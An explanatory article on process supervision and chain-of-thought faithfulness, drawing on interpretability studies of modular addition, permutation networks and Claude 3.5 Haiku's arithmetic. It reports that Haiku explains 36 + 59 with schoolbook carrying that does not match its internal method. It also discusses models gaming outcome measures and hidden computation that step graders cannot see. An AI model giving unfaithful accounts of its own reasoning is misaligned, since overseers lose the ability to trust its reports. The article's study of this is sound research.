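# Process supervision when a model's real method differs from its written steps

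## What process supervision is and what it assumes

Process supervision trains a language model by grading the steps it writes on the way to an answer, whereas outcome supervision grades only the answer. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and the non-profit Ought worked out the distinction in 2022 and 2023, experimenting mostly on school and competition mathematics. They hoped for solutions with fewer mistakes and for reasoning that people could read and approve. The second hope depends on the assumption that the written steps reflect how the model actually reaches its answer.

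### Passes, steps and rewards

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and produces the next token, which is a word or part of a word. One run through the network's layers is a forward pass, and it yields one token. To get a whole sentence, the software attaches the new token to the text and runs the network again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

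S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_k is the text after k passes, M is the network and ⊕ means "attach to the end". Nothing else carries over between passes. (Real systems do keep a cache of intermediate values, but it holds only what the network would recompute from the text anyway.) Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in front of a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board each time.

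Suppose a model is asked how many pens Mia has left if she buys 3 boxes of 12 and gives away 7. It can answer "29" at once, but it must then do the whole calculation in the pass that produces the number. Or it can first write "3 × 12 = 36" and "36 − 7 = 29". The text a model writes before its final answer is its chain of thought. On hard problems, the model needs this text as working memory. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information within a pass moves only upward through a fixed stack of layers, so any sufficiently long series of dependent calculations has to go through the written text at some point.

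Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts. The model produces solutions, a grader assigns each one a number (the reward), and an update to the network's weights makes the better choices more probable next time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the quantity that commonly drives the update as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the next piece of text. Q is the expected reward after writing a, and V is the average expected reward from s. If A is positive, the update makes a more likely. It does this by strengthening whatever computation produced the rewarded text, and the grader doesn't choose which computation that is.

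Outcome supervision of the pen problem gives a reward of 1 if the last number is 29 and 0 otherwise, so a solution that runs "3 + 12 = 36, 36 − 7 = 29" gets a reward of 1. Process supervision scores each line, so "3 + 12 = 36" gets a low score and the model gets a signal about where the mistake was. The scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a second model trained to grade steps.

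### What its proponents promised

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first careful comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Using grade-school word problems, they trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model on final answers alone and another to imitate human solutions line by line. The two versions got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Human raters then checked solutions with correct final answers and found at least one bad step in 19.8% of those from the answer-trained version, compared with 11.4% from the imitation-trained version. In one flawed solution, to a problem about a man who changes face masks, the model reached the correct total of 12 by using the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

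Uesato and colleagues cut such errors to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%. This is weaker evidence for grading steps than it looks, because although the system first learned to imitate human solutions, the reward model that then improved it was trained only on final answers. The version with a step-trained reward model scored 3.8%, and raters disagreed too much for the two results to be distinguished. The answer-trained reward model had in effect learned to check steps, since its scores matched human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

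OpenAI reported a clearer win for step grading the next year, on harder problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports solving 78.2% of a sample of competition problems with a step-trained reward model. On recent science and mathematics exams, that model reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome-trained one. The accompanying announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (OpenAI, 2023), says that safety methods often reduce performance (the "alignment tax"), but that process supervision improved it, at least in mathematics. It also says the method directly trains a model to write reasoning that people would approve.

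The experiment did not test that last claim. Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and used the step scores only to pick the best of many finished solutions. They acknowledge this and call training that model with reinforcement learning a natural next step. The result is good evidence that step-trained graders choose solutions well, but not about how training on the grades would affect a model's reasoning.

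The argument for inspecting process predates both OpenAI documents and applies beyond mathematics. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, written for Ought, observe that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had launched one before, because they understood the plan and the parts. For many of the tasks people most want help with, such as long-range policy, outcomes arrive too late to train on. Where outcomes do arrive, a capable system may learn to game the measurement. Stuhlmüller and Byun would instead split a long task into short ones that make sense separately, with human demonstrations or feedback on each, and they call the result safety by construction. For a literature review, the short tasks are clarifying the question, finding candidate papers, checking each for relevance and bias, and then writing the synthesis.

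### The assumption

A person or model grading steps sees the problem and the text. The network's internal activity is out of view. Approving the text therefore amounts to approving the model's reasoning only on one condition:

*The text that the grader scores describes the computation that produced the answer.*

A model's real method is the computation inside its network that produces the answer, as far as causal tests can establish it. The standard method is what a trained person would write down for the task, such as multiplying 3 by 12 and taking away 7.

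Some uses of process supervision don't depend on the assumption that a model's written steps match its real method. A pupil reading a worked solution needs the lines to be correct, however the network produced them. Picking the best of a hundred finished solutions doesn't require the assumption either. But the claim that a model has learned to follow a human-approved process does depend on it, as does any plan to catch bad reasoning by reading the written steps. Uesato and colleagues caution that written traces need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations.

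Researchers have not widely adopted this caution. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) still lists "more faithful stepwise reasoning" among the things process feedback encourages. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. By that count, 217 based a central claim on the assumption that the written steps accurately describe the model's reasoning.

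### Valid, load-bearing, faithful

Part of the trouble is that "faithful" gets used for several different properties. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) defines a faithful thinking process as one that is procedurally correct and causally coupled to the answer. A step could satisfy both and still misdescribe how the model worked. Barez and colleagues include sound reasoning among their conditions for a faithful explanation, while granting in the same passage that a model can itself reason badly, in which case a true account of it would be unsound. It seems cleaner to keep the properties apart:

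- A step is **valid** if it is logically correct.
- A step is **load-bearing** if the later computation uses it, so that changing it changes the answer.
- A step is **faithful** if it correctly describes the computation that produced the answer.

Any one of these can occur without the other two. The invented cases below use the pen problem. In the last one, somebody has written "32" in the margin of the question.

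| Written step | What happened in the network | Valid | Load-bearing | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 12 = 36" | It had 29 stored from a near-identical training problem, and answers 29 whatever this line contains | Yes | No | No |
| "12 + 12 + 12 = 35" | It retrieved a wrong value for 3 × 12 without adding anything; a later pass takes 7 from the written 35 and gives 28 | No | Yes | No |
| "The margin has 32, so the answer is 32" | It copied 32 directly from the question, and would have done so without this line | No | No | Yes |

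Real transcripts contain similar oddities, including written errors that the model later corrects without saying so. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a right triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 to compute the perimeter, without mentioning the change. A grader would rightly mark down the step with the 16, but would still not know how the model got 13.

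A chain of thought can be faithful without being exhaustive. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply to an earlier version of the argument by Barez and colleagues, objects that some tests count a chain of thought as unfaithful when it is merely incomplete. It proposes that a chain of thought has enough detail if an observer can use it to predict the same answer. Barez and colleagues want the text to include the causes that mattered and to get the relations between them right, but they too do not require it to list every internal operation.

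Of the three properties, only validity can be checked by reading the steps. Finding out whether a step is load-bearing takes an experiment, and the choice of experiment affects the result. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small models chains of two to six facts about made-up words to follow. When they edited a written step and let the model Qwen3-4B continue, its answer changed to the one the edit implied in 88.2% of cases. They also did a parallel run with one fact altered so that the same step produced a different word. When they copied the internal activity from that step into the original run and left the text unchanged, the answer changed to the one the different word implied in 76.9% of cases. This suggests that most steps in this artificial task were load-bearing, though fewer than the text edits indicated.

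It is also hard to tell from a step's wording whether it affects the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model many times from each point in its solution to a geometry problem and measured how often it reached its original answer. A line about a possible error in the problem setup made no difference. A later line that read almost the same, about a possible error in a point's coordinates, raised that rate from about 52% to about 94%. Judge models that Du and colleagues trained to spot the important steps did reasonably well on solutions with wrong answers but poorly on those with right answers.

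Faithfulness is harder to establish than either, since it requires knowing the real method.

### A plan and a hope

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Steven Byrnes (2023) imagines an AI whose task is to design a cheaper lidar sensor for cars. It computes for a while and prints a first step, which is to list the technical approaches, then computes some more and prints step 1.1, and so on. Auditors grade a sample of the printouts. Each printout is the output of an unseen process that ran just before it. The scheme is attractive because the printouts look like a record of these processes, but even a line such as "3 × 12 = 36" is a small outcome, and grading it is outcome supervision of whatever the network did to produce it.

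Byrnes called the name "process-based" almost a shell game because it blurs what developers do with what they hope is true. They collect printouts, grade them and update the model, hoping that the printed process is the only relevant one going on.

Byrnes presents this as his first reaction. After a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky, he concluded that Karnofsky's version of the idea (now also called MONA) got its safety from something other than the printouts describing the model's work, and could tolerate five hours of unseen work between printouts. That resolves the issue for Karnofsky's version, but not for anyone who wants to read the printouts as a description.

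Stuhlmüller and Byun could instead reply that the unseen part should be kept small. They want designers to limit both the amount of "black-box compute" and the uninterpretable state that passes between components. In a language model, the natural unit of this compute is the forward pass, which can do only a limited amount of computation before the model must output a token. Byrnes takes this restriction to be central to their proposal but does not discuss it, though he accepts that a single pass may be too short to form a dangerous plan. If the hidden steps really were small, he would no longer worry about a sudden betrayal, but he would doubt that the AI could do much useful work.

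The reply limits how much hidden computation there can be, but doesn't identify that computation. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42 needs all the earlier entries to reach 42, but the list doesn't show how the program got from one entry to the next. The program could even compute two terms at a time and write down only the second.

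If a step is small enough, it may not matter how the model produced it, just as anyone can check a pocket calculator's answer of 36 without knowing how it was computed. That seems right for the pen problem, and it is probably the best defence of process supervision, but it depends on two conditions. The first is that every step is small enough to check outright. Korbak and colleagues expect that as models manage more complex reasoning internally, fewer tasks will force them to write it out. The second is that the parts are separate. Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind components with their own roles and feedback, and they concede that the weights inside any neural network are always, to some extent, whatever happens to work. A chain of thought from one large network has no such separation, because the same network writes every line with access to the full question and may have determined the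 answer before it writes the first.

Suppose two models both write "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 7 = 29", but one did the arithmetic while the other had memorised 29 and filled in the steps. A step grader gives them the same marks. A third model truthfully writes that it recognised the problem and recalled the answer. A grader following OpenAI's labelling instructions would probably mark it down, because they ask for correct steps with easily verified computations. Korbak and colleagues note that under pure outcome supervision, the only pressure on the written steps is to help reach a correct answer. Grading the steps adds pressure to look right, which they think might make the steps less faithful but might also lead models to reason in safer ways. It remains unsettled whether the grade rewards a model for reporting the method it used or for performing the standard one.

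## The method small networks learn for modular addition

Researchers still understand only part of how large language models really work out their answers. They have made the most progress with very small networks that do a single task, usually modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number, the modulus, as the hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 is 2, and a person would show the working as "5 + 4 = 9, 9 − 7 = 2". The small networks also get 2, but the evidence suggests that they never work out the 9.

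### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on part of a table that gives the result of an operation for every pair of inputs, and had them fill in the rest. Each number enters the network as an unrelated symbol, with no digits and nothing to show that 5 comes after 4, so the network can't add column by column and carry.

In one run, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all its training entries right within 1,000 updates. It showed almost no ability on the other half until about 100,000 updates, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of those right. This late jump from memorising the training examples to solving unseen ones is called grokking. It often came sooner with weight decay, which keeps shrinking a network's weights during training so that only the useful ones stay large. On one task, networks with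 weight decay needed fewer than half as many examples as networks with most of the other training variants.

Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network that had grokked modular addition. When they drew a line from each number to the one 8 higher, the lines formed a ring. They didn't establish what the network did with this ring.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network does addition modulo 113. The network was a transformer, the design behind current language models, with only one layer. It takes in a, b and an equals sign, and looks up a list of 128 learned numbers (an embedding) for each. An attention step moves information from a and b to the position of the equals sign, and the result goes through 512 simple units, or neurons. The network then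 gives each of the 113 candidate answers a score, and its answer is the one with the highest score. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs for 40,000 passes through the data (epochs). It soon got every training pair right, but took about 10,000 epochs to do nearly as well on the others.

The method found in the weights treats numbers as angles. It uses w_k = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is a chosen whole number called the frequency. The computation has four steps.

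1. The embedding turns a into a point on a circle at the angle α = w_k a, with coordinates cos α and sin α. It does the same for b, at the angle β = w_k b.
2. The attention step and the neurons combine the two points into a third, whose angle is the sum of theirs:

   cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

   sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

3. The output weights compare this point with the position of each candidate c, which is at the angle γ = w_k c:

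   cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

4. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the results:

   score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or p, so every term in the sum is 1, and every other candidate gives a smaller sum.

To see this with 5 + 4 modulo 7, start with frequency 1, where each number is a seventh of a turn (about 51.4°) past the one before. That puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Their sum is 462.9°, a full turn plus 102.9°, which is exactly where 2 sits. In coordinates, 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43), and the formulas in step 2 turn these into (−0.22, 0.97), the coordinates of 2. Adding in frequencies 2 and 3 gives the full scores:

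| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The wrong candidates all tie because the cosines of seven evenly spaced points on a circle sum to 0. One of these cosines is 1, so the other six sum to −1. Those six form three pairs of equal values, so adding one value from each pair gives −0.5.

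Neither line of the human working appears in this computation. It doesn't represent 9 and 2 differently, because nine sevenths of a turn and two sevenths of a turn end at the same point on the circle. For the same reason, it has no step that subtracts 7.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but modulo 113, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 against the right answer's 1, and a slight error could swap them. Adding scores from several frequencies widens the gap, because each frequency gives its near-top scores to different wrong answers. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove a formula for how many frequencies suffice. For modulus 113, it implies that five random frequencies have at least an 87% chance of putting the right answer more than 0.5 ahead of all the others, where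 the maximum score is 5. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### Evidence from removing parts

A network may not rely on the sines found in its weights, so Nanda and colleagues also deleted components (a method called ablation) and measured the change in the loss, which is low when the network puts high probability on the right answers. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise.

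A similar test on the neurons looked at the only ten quantities the method needs from them, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing them left the network worse than random guessing. The account of individual neurons is less exact. A single frequency explained most of the behaviour of 433 of the 512 neurons but fitted the other 79 less well.

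Knowing the final method also let them watch it develop. They computed two further losses at each stage of training. Restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies, so it measures how well the circle method works alone. Excluded loss removes them and tests the network on its training pairs, so it measures how well the network can manage by memory. Training fell into three phases:

- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The network learned its training pairs by heart and made no use of the key frequencies.
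- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was moving from memory to the circle method. Its ordinary losses, on training and test pairs alike, stayed flat.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers, and performance on the test pairs suddenly improved.

The middle phase matters most for process supervision. For 8,000 epochs, the network was changing how it answered the training pairs, but neither its training results nor its test results showed the change. Someone who could see only the outputs would have noticed the new method well after it had formed.

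The reasons for this are less clear. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other constraint on the weights, and they think the constraint favours the circle method because that method works with smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that this picture of two competing circuits has since led to successful predictions. The weight-decay explanation can't be complete, though, because the division network that took a million updates had no weight decay. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) adds that the usefulness of sines doesn't explain why training finds them, and tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data.

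Circles also appear in multiplication. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of some power of 3. For instance, 3⁵ leaves 5 and 3⁴ leaves 4, so we can multiply 5 by 4 by adding the exponents. The result, 3⁹, leaves 6, as does 20. Power and colleagues had pointed out that a network which receives only symbols can't distinguish multiplication modulo a prime p (leaving out zero) from addition modulo p − 1. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses this idea to analyse a trained transformer's multiplication as rotation on circles ordered by exponent. People once multiplied with logarithm tables on the same principle, but hardly anyone would write this method down as their working for 5 × 4.

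### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this rotation method the Clock and described a second one. It compared two transformers on addition modulo 59. One had an ordinary attention step, and the other had its attention fixed at a constant, so that step could only add the embeddings of a and b.

The Clock needs products such as cos(w_k a) × cos(w_k b), which ordinary attention can supply. A network that can only add has to do something else. According to Zhong and colleagues, it takes the midpoint between a and b, which lies inside the circle:

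midpoint = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2) )

The bracket depends only on the sum, and the factor in front only moves the point nearer to the centre or across to the other side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. These lines divide the disc into slices, and the network has to determine which slice the midpoint is in, hence the name Pizza. The angle in the bracket is half the angle of the answer, so the neurons have to double it. They can do this without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and absolute values are easy for neurons to produce. The resulting score at each frequency is

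|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. For example, 1 + 1, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 all equal 2 modulo 7. With frequency 1 alone, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three sums. The Pizza gives it 1 for 1 + 1, about 0.90 for 5 + 4, and only 0.22 for 6 + 3. The last score is low because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre, where the slices meet.

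Using several circles makes up for this weakness, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle, it got 32.8% of all sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and the full network got 100%.

Both networks were perfectly accurate, so identifying which method each used meant looking at the scores behind their answers. One test measures how much the score of the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, compared with how much it varies overall. A low value points to the Pizza. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. Another test measures whether small changes to a's embedding and to b's embedding affect a score in the same way. They should under the Pizza, because it uses the midpoint of the two embeddings,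 which depends equally on both. The similarity was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the other.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention settings between the two extremes. The learned method switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, though some networks appeared to be hybrids. All of them had perfect accuracy. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for arranging their numbers on circles, and around 10% of the deeper ones did. In others the numbers lay along lines or looping three-dimensional curves. The study did not explain these, so it gave no account of the real method for most of its networks.

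### One method or two

In 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of one general strategy, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the networks, each neuron responds to a cluster of answers that lie close together on one circle. The clusters on different circles overlap at the right answer, and the network picks the answer with the most support.

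They had expected networks to use the theorem exactly when the modulus had suitable factors. Some networks favored frequencies that divided the modulus, but neurons with those frequencies behaved much like the others. The looser version of the strategy described both kinds of neuron, in networks with and without attention and with one to four layers.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, a supposed Clock and a supposed Pizza, and examined the signals going into the neurons. A Clock's signals should lie on a circle, but in both networks they filled a disc, as midpoints do. Both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together.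 Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. The exception was a design without attention that kept a and b separate instead of adding them. It produced a doughnut-shaped surface, which becomes the disc when flattened.

This seems to be strong evidence that the Clock doesn't describe those networks, particularly since they include one of the original examples. It doesn't directly settle how the modulus-113 network works, because all the experiments used modulus 59. Not all researchers have adopted the revision. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the modulus-113 network as a Clock. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) also reports rotation in networks that have grokked modular addition, using an automated method that assumes no particular algorithm.

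The disagreement is narrower than the names suggest. Everyone involved agrees that these networks place numbers on circles, use a limited set of frequencies, and give the highest score to the candidate that matches a + b. They disagree about how the network does the addition itself, getting from the positions of a and b to the position of the sum.

### The same dispute over permutations

A sharper disagreement arose over a related task. A permutation of five objects is one of the 120 ways to reorder them, and applying two permutations in sequence gives a third. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to work out the third from the first two.

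They concluded that the networks represent each permutation as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with the matrix for each candidate. This would make modular addition a special case in which the matrices are rotations. Their evidence looked solid. Two of the predicted patterns accounted for 84.8% of the variation in one network's scores, and removing the main matrix product from its neurons raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than guessing.

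Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and came to a different conclusion. Each neuron seemed to test whether the result belonged to one set of permutations (a coset), such as all those that put a particular object in a particular position. The neuron is active only when the result is not in its set. The answers to 25 such tests are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations by elimination. The researchers found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from one trivial case.

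Stander and colleagues argue that most of the earlier evidence fits their theory equally well, because a network that sorts permutations into these groups will also show the predicted matrix patterns as a by-product. They altered 128 trained networks to test their theory, which implies that what matters is whether the two inputs to a neuron cancel out. Flipping the sign of one input reduced accuracy to 0%, while flipping both left it at 100%. When they then changed the neurons so that negative totals counted as much as positive ones, the networks performed even better, which the matrix theory gives no reason to expect.

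Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had missed part of the structure. Each network contains small sets of vectors, like the corners of a regular solid, which a permutation shuffles among themselves. This structure explains both the matrix patterns and the groups.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without running the network on every input. The better someone understands a network, the higher the minimum they should be able to prove. Across 100 networks, the minimums they proved from their own explanation averaged 50.4%, with about half close to 100% and the rest at 0%. Those they proved from the coset explanation were all 0%. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, since turning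 an informal idea into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic. Still, they claim to understand only about half of their networks, even though all of them have one hidden layer and were trained on a task that mathematicians understand completely.

Their most worrying result came from repeating the alterations that Stander and colleagues had used as tests. Wu and colleagues made them to a network for which the coset explanation could not be true and got results in the same direction, so a wrong explanation can pass these tests. They conclude that tests of this kind may be good at refuting an explanation but are weaker at confirming one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reaches a similar, more general conclusion, finding that several different algorithms can pass the usual causal tests for the same network. When researchers use causal tests to identify a model's real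 method, then, they have an explanation that has not been refuted so far, and other explanations may also pass.

### What a faithful report would say

Suppose one of these networks could write out its working for 5 + 4 modulo 7. Here are four invented reports, all ending in the right answer:

| Report | When it would be faithful |
|---|---|
| "5 + 4 = 9, 9 − 7 = 2" | On none of the accounts above |
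| "I turned by 5 and then by 4 on several circles, and 2 was the best match for where I stopped" | If the network is a Clock |
| "I took the midpoint of 5 and 4 on several circles, and 2 was the best match for the slices they fell in" | If the network is a Pizza |
| "Several circles each narrowed the answer to a cluster of numbers, and 2 had the most support" | If McCracken and colleagues are right, for a Clock or a Pizza |

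Almost any grader would approve of the schoolbook report. Each of its lines is valid, but none describes what the network did. The network's method gives the right answer on every possible input, and the Clock version is close to how people work out that a three-hour meeting starting at ten ends at one. A grader who rewarded only the schoolbook report would be penalising a sound method for being unfamiliar.

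Replacing the schoolbook solution with a circle-based one would not solve the grader's problem either. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture and training data learned different sets of matrix patterns, depending only on their random starting weights. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* notes that in modular addition, networks can differ in which frequencies they use and how many. A detailed report could therefore be true of one network and false of another that gives the same answers, so a grader would have to examine the network that wrote the report.

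The level of detail also matters. The report about clusters is the vaguest of those that mention circles, and the most likely to remain accurate however researchers settle the dispute over the Clock and Pizza algorithms. A grader who demanded more detail would be asking about the step on which experts disagree. This is one reason to want reports that are accurate at a coarse level before asking for complete ones, although a coarse report also reveals less about how the model might go wrong.

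These networks write no steps, so applying the result to process supervision is hypothetical. They output a single number from a single forward pass, so there is no chain of thought to grade and no written method that could differ from the real one. They also learned only one task, with so few possible inputs that researchers could check every one, and the analysis still took a great deal of manual work. They show that a network can be completely accurate without using the standard method, but not how often this happens in models that must also explain their answers. Language models must do so, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) compares the addition circuit in at least one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, to the one in these small networks.

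## How language models add and how they say they add

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how its 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and compared this with the model's own explanation. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Haiku described the method taught in schools, but the researchers found a different one inside the network.

### 36 + 59 inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

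The researchers gave Haiku the text "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it arrived at 95. Single neurons in a large model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a set of substitute units (features) that imitate the network's activity and are easier to interpret. They recorded when each feature was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and then mapped which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. The main steps were these:

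1. For each of the two numbers, some features respond to the last digit (6 or 9) and others to the approximate size.
2. On one path, the features for size activate a feature for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92".
3. On a parallel path, the features for the last digits activate a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates one for "the sum ends in 5".
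4. Together the two results favour 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The features in the middle of each path work like entries in a lookup table. The network needs them because it has to recognise particular combinations of inputs before it can represent their sum. A feature adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and becomes active if the total is above zero. To detect "the sum is 5", a single feature would need positive totals for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them would also be positive, and the feature would be active for a sum of 4 or 6 as well.

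To check the map, the researchers reversed the activity of chosen features and looked at what changed. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" produced 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the researchers advise against reading too much into the exact digits. Interfering with the features for size disrupted the estimate but didn't affect the last-digit path.

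The same lookup feature is also active outside sums written with a plus sign. In one case, Haiku had to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first issue appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

### Haiku's own account

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced the one-word answer and found that Haiku had used the same features as before.

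| What Haiku wrote | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15 | A lookup from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5" |
| Carried the 1 | No separate carrying step |
| 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | An estimate of the whole sum, "near 92", which the last digit then narrowed down to 95 |

All three lines are valid. The first is also roughly faithful, since Haiku seems to have memorised the last digits of one-digit sums. The other two don't match anything the researchers found. Carrying was unnecessary because an estimate based on the full numbers 36 and 59 already allows for the ones adding up to more than ten.

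Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from how models learn. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, who usually describe carrying when they explain 36 + 59. But it can't learn from text how to get 95 within a forward pass, so it has to develop its own method as training adjusts its weights. Nothing in the training requires the explanation to match that method.

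The researchers didn't test this hypothesis, but it fits the case well. If it is right, Haiku would have given the same explanation about carrying regardless of how its network had computed the sum. A model that really did carry would give a faithful explanation only by coincidence, and a grader could learn nothing about either model's method from the explanation. Some researchers have tried to fix this by training models to explain their own computations.

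### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started with how models represent numbers, whereas the Haiku study followed the path from the question to the answer. They studied three freely available models with between 6 and 8 billion parameters. On the same 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B scored 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.0%.

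In GPT-J, the internal activity for a number a changed partly in step with its size and partly in cycles. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled it with nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each period T gives a circle, as in the small networks that do modular addition. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily in one direction traces a helix, which is what Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole representation. The number 36 is at position 0 on the circle of period 2, 1 on the circle of period 5, 6 on the circle of period 10 and 36 on the circle of period 100. These periods suit decimal numbers. For example, the circle of period 10 represents the last digit, and the circle of period 2 shows whether the number is even.

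To test whether the model uses the helix, they copied internal activity from one run of the model into another, a method called patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activity for that number with the activity for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. Patching in the real activity raised the score by up to 8.34. Patching in only the nine quantities of the helix raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial of nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the activity did about as much damage as removing all the activity for that number.

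This is good evidence that GPT-J adds with the help of the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark go further and argue that it uses the Clock, the rotation method researchers first proposed for small networks. On their account, parts of layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

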